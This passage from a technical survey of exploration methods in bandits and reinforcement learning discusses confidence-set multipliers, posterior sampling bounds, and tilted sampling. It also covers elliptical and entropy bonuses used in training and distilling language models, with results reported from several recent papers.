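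This is probably because the ellipsoid has to cover the error in every direction and every round at once. In this simulation, the self-normalised formula would give a multiplier of about 10 after 1,000 rounds if the data were spread evenly over the ten directions. The actual value is somewhat lower because the learner concentrates on a few good actions. For one prediction chosen in advance, a multiplier of about 2 is enough for 95% confidence.

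So the theoretical $\beta$ is best read as a guide to how the radius must grow with $d$ and $T$, and its numerical value is a poor setting for an algorithm. The tuned result is also limited because it averages over problems drawn from a known prior. Such an average can hide the linear regret that a small multiplier can cause on a particular problem, such as the polygon of Ben Yahmed and colleagues.

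### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, does not require choosing a multiplier. In each round, the learner updates its prior over functions with the data, draws one function from the posterior and takes the action that maximises it.

For example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and the prior is nearly flat. One action has averaged a reward of 0.5 over 100 trials, and another has averaged 0 over 4 trials. The difference between their mean rewards has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.51, so the learner picks the second action with probability 16%. If the second action's average is still 0 after 25 trials, that probability falls to about 1%.

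Confidence sets enter only the analysis. Given the past data, the drawn action $a_t$ has the same distribution as the best action $a^\star$, so for any function $U_t$ of the actions computed from those data,

$$\mathbb E\big[f^\star(a^\star)-f^\star(a_t)\big]=\mathbb E\big[U_t(a_t)-f^\star(a_t)\big]+\mathbb E\big[f^\star(a^\star)-U_t(a^\star)\big].$$

If $U_t$ is an upper confidence bound, the last term is at most zero except when the bound fails, and the sum of widths controls the other term. An optimistic learner's regret depends on the bound it uses. Posterior sampling never computes $U_t$, and the identity holds for every $U_t$, so its regret can be analysed with the tightest bound anyone can prove, without changing the algorithm.

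Randomised exploration can also require much less computation than exploration bonuses. If the actions form a polytope and rewards are linear, solving a linear program gives the best action for a sampled function. Maximising a linear estimate plus an elliptical bonus over the same polytope is NP-hard.

These expectations average over the prior, so the bound guarantees little for an individual problem that is unlikely under the prior. Russo and Van Roy show that a wrong prior multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio of the true prior density to the assumed one. This gives no bound if the assumed prior excludes functions that could be true.

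In *GEC*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) restore some optimism to posterior sampling by shifting the prior towards hypotheses that predict high values, in order to obtain worst-case guarantees. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes for a wide range of problems, including some in which the learner can't observe the full state. They expect posterior sampling to be easier to approximate, for example with ensembles, than optimistic search, but their theorems don't cover such approximations.

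For problems with finitely many states, whether plain posterior sampling attains the best possible rate under every prior was open until this year. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it does. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and dynamics that can differ between steps, the expected regret under any prior is of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2,$$

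up to logarithms. For $S=A=H=10$, the first term is the larger one after about 100,000 episodes. For linear mixtures with known rewards, they prove order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which also matches the lower bound.

As in value iteration, the proof is difficult because the sampled transition model and its optimal values depend on the same data. LSVI-UCB needs a net over value functions to handle this dependence. Goo and Hong instead define a confidence set that tests each candidate model on its own optimal values. For a model fixed in advance, these values are also fixed, so an ordinary Bernstein bound shows that the true model passes the test with high probability. Given the data, the sampled model has the same distribution as the true one, so it passes with the same probability.

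The difference between the two models' value functions still depends on the data and introduces an extra factor of $\sqrt S$. The proof bounds the variance of that difference in terms of the model errors and the regret, so the factor appears only in the term that doesn't grow with $K$. The theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior and exact planning in the sampled model, and a neural network provides neither.

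### Learning to sample instead of maximise

Language models usually choose their outputs at random, and training often rewards good outputs while penalising departures from a reference model. The ideal result is then a distribution. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* asks how fast a bandit learner can approach

$$p^\star(a)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta f^\star(a)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference distribution and a larger $\eta$ puts more weight on high rewards. Regret here is the sum over rounds of $\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p^\star)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution the learner samples from and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far it is from $p^\star$. This equals the loss in expected reward minus the penalty.

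The optimistic version replaces $f^\star$ with its upper confidence bound. Apart from a small term for failed bounds, its expected regret is at most the smaller of

$$\mathbb E\sum_t w_t(a_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac\eta2\,\mathbb E\sum_t w_t(a_t)^2 .$$

The widths are squared because the penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the distribution has only a second-order effect. By the argument with the squared eluder coefficient, the squared widths typically sum to a power of $\log T$, while the widths sum to order $\sqrt T$. For ten actions with values between 0 and 1, $\beta\approx92$, $\eta=1$ and a million rounds, the bound from squared widths is about 22,000 and the bound from widths is about 211,000.

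The paper proves a similar result for posterior sampling. Sampling from the plain estimate, without optimism, also gives logarithmic growth in standard models, but the bound is larger by a factor of $e^{\eta C}$ for rewards between 0 and $C$. For $\eta=10$ and $C=1$, this factor is about 22,000.

This doesn't contradict the $\sqrt T$ lower bounds for bandits, because the target is easier. With two actions with rewards 1 and 0, a uniform reference and $\eta=1$, the target distribution picks the worse action 27% of the time. A learner that matches this distribution exactly has no regret in the new sense but linear regret in the usual one. The results are purely theoretical and assume exact sampling.

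### Elliptical bonuses for language models

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) apply the elliptical formula to whole responses. They average the last-layer activations over the tokens of a response and randomly project the result to 512 dimensions. In their comparison, averaging was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the activations at one of the last tokens.

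Their first test involves no training. A model generates many candidate responses to a prompt, and the algorithm repeatedly picks the one with the largest $u$ given those already picked. A verifier then checks the selection. With Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct as the model, this selection method improved verifier efficiency by over 50% compared with random sampling on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and an arithmetic game. It reduces verifier calls but doesn't save computation, because the model still has to generate all the candidates.

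For training, they add a multiple of $u$ to the reward in GRPO, a standard method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, their trained 7-billion-parameter model scored as high with 80 samples as plain GRPO did with 256. It did slightly worse than Unlikeliness, another exploration method, with fewer than 64 samples and better with more.

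Besides having different features, this bonus differs from a confidence width by using $u$ instead of $\sqrt u$ and a Gram matrix that contains only the current group of responses to the same prompt. If seven of eight responses have identical features and the eighth's are orthogonal to them, their scores are about 0.14 and 1 for a small $\lambda$. If the same eight responses appear again later in training, they get the same scores. The bonus therefore rewards variety within a group and doesn't shrink as the learner gathers data. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reuses it as an option, with a projection to 256 dimensions.

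Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) present DEPO in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The algorithm trains a language model on comparisons between two responses and builds its Gram matrix from the feature differences of all past pairs. They prove that the elliptical bonus covers the error in the reward difference if rewards are linear in known features. The multiplier in the proof contains the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope, and this reciprocal is about 150 when reward differences can reach 5.

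The implemented version takes its features from a frozen copy of the model and replaces the multiplier with a constant divided by the median elliptical factor of past pairs. This keeps the typical bonus the same size throughout training, whereas a confidence bound would shrink. The bonus still directs exploration towards less familiar pairs, but its size no longer reflects the likely error.

In the training objective, the bonus $b$ appears inside a logistic function, $\sigma(z+b)$, where $z$ is the scaled logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference. The slope of $\sigma$ is greatest at zero, so the bonus strengthens the push towards a response only if $z<-b/2$. It therefore mainly helps responses that the model has already made less likely, which fits the aim of not abandoning them too early. Zhang and colleagues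 report consistent improvements over strong baselines.

Other methods drop the confidence argument. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for responses that have high perplexity under the model itself, and caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the original reward. The cap prevents the model from earning bonuses for unusual but meaningless responses. But it also gives no bonus to a response with a reward of exactly zero, even though optimism matters most before the learner has found any reward.

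### Least squares in policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a larger teacher. In the on-policy form, the student generates the responses and the teacher provides a probability for each token. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a reward-learning problem. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and a reference model's, and the student should maximise this reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference.

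Their theoretical algorithm builds Russo and Van Roy's confidence set, with squared radius $\beta$, around a least-squares fit of the reward to all past tokens. For each token it takes the highest reward $r^+$ in that set, and the next student samples tokens in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r^+}$. For a class of $N$ functions with values between $-B$ and $B$, and noise with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, they use

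$$\beta=\max\Big\{4B^2,\;16\sigma^2\log\frac{2NK}\delta+2\lambda\Big\}$$

over $K$ rounds of training. The set has to be centred on the fit. Around the noisy targets themselves, the squared noise would add up with every token, and even the true reward would soon fall outside.

As in tilted sampling, the loss in each round is at most a sum of squared errors. The total KL divergence from the ideal student is therefore at most of order $d_E\log(NK)$, where $d_E$ is a form of the squared eluder coefficient. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward and that the teacher's log-probabilities are correct on average. Because the confidence set stays fixed while the student generates a response, $d_E$ can grow with response length, which reaches 7,168 tokens in the experiments.

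The algorithm they ran, LSPD, computes no confidence set. It minimises the average over tokens of

$$\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y\mid x)\big)^2-0.1\cdot\mathrm{entropy},$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token and the entropy is that of the student's next-token distribution. For the rare very large differences, a linear penalty replaces the square. The entropy term stands in for the optimistic reward and encourages variety, but it doesn't depend on how much data the student has seen at $x$. The logarithmic regret bound therefore doesn't apply to it.

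Li and colleagues tested three teacher-student pairs from the Qwen3 family on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the averages over all 18 combinations:

| Method | Accuracy per response (%) | At least one of 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 29.6 | 51 |
| On-policy distillation with an entropy-based correction | 30.7 | 52 |
| LSPD | 31.6 | 53 |
| LSPD with replayed data | 31.5 | 55 |

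The gains are modest, and some of the benchmarks are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to the last column for that benchmark. In tests with one teacher-student pair, removing the entropy term from LSPD lowered accuracy per response by 0.2 points and the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 responses by 2.3 points.

With replay, LSPD needed the student to write about 10 batches of new responses, while the other methods needed at least 40. But it made 256 parameter updates per batch, compared with 4 without replay, so 10 batches with replay involve 2,560 updates, while 40 batches without it involve 160.
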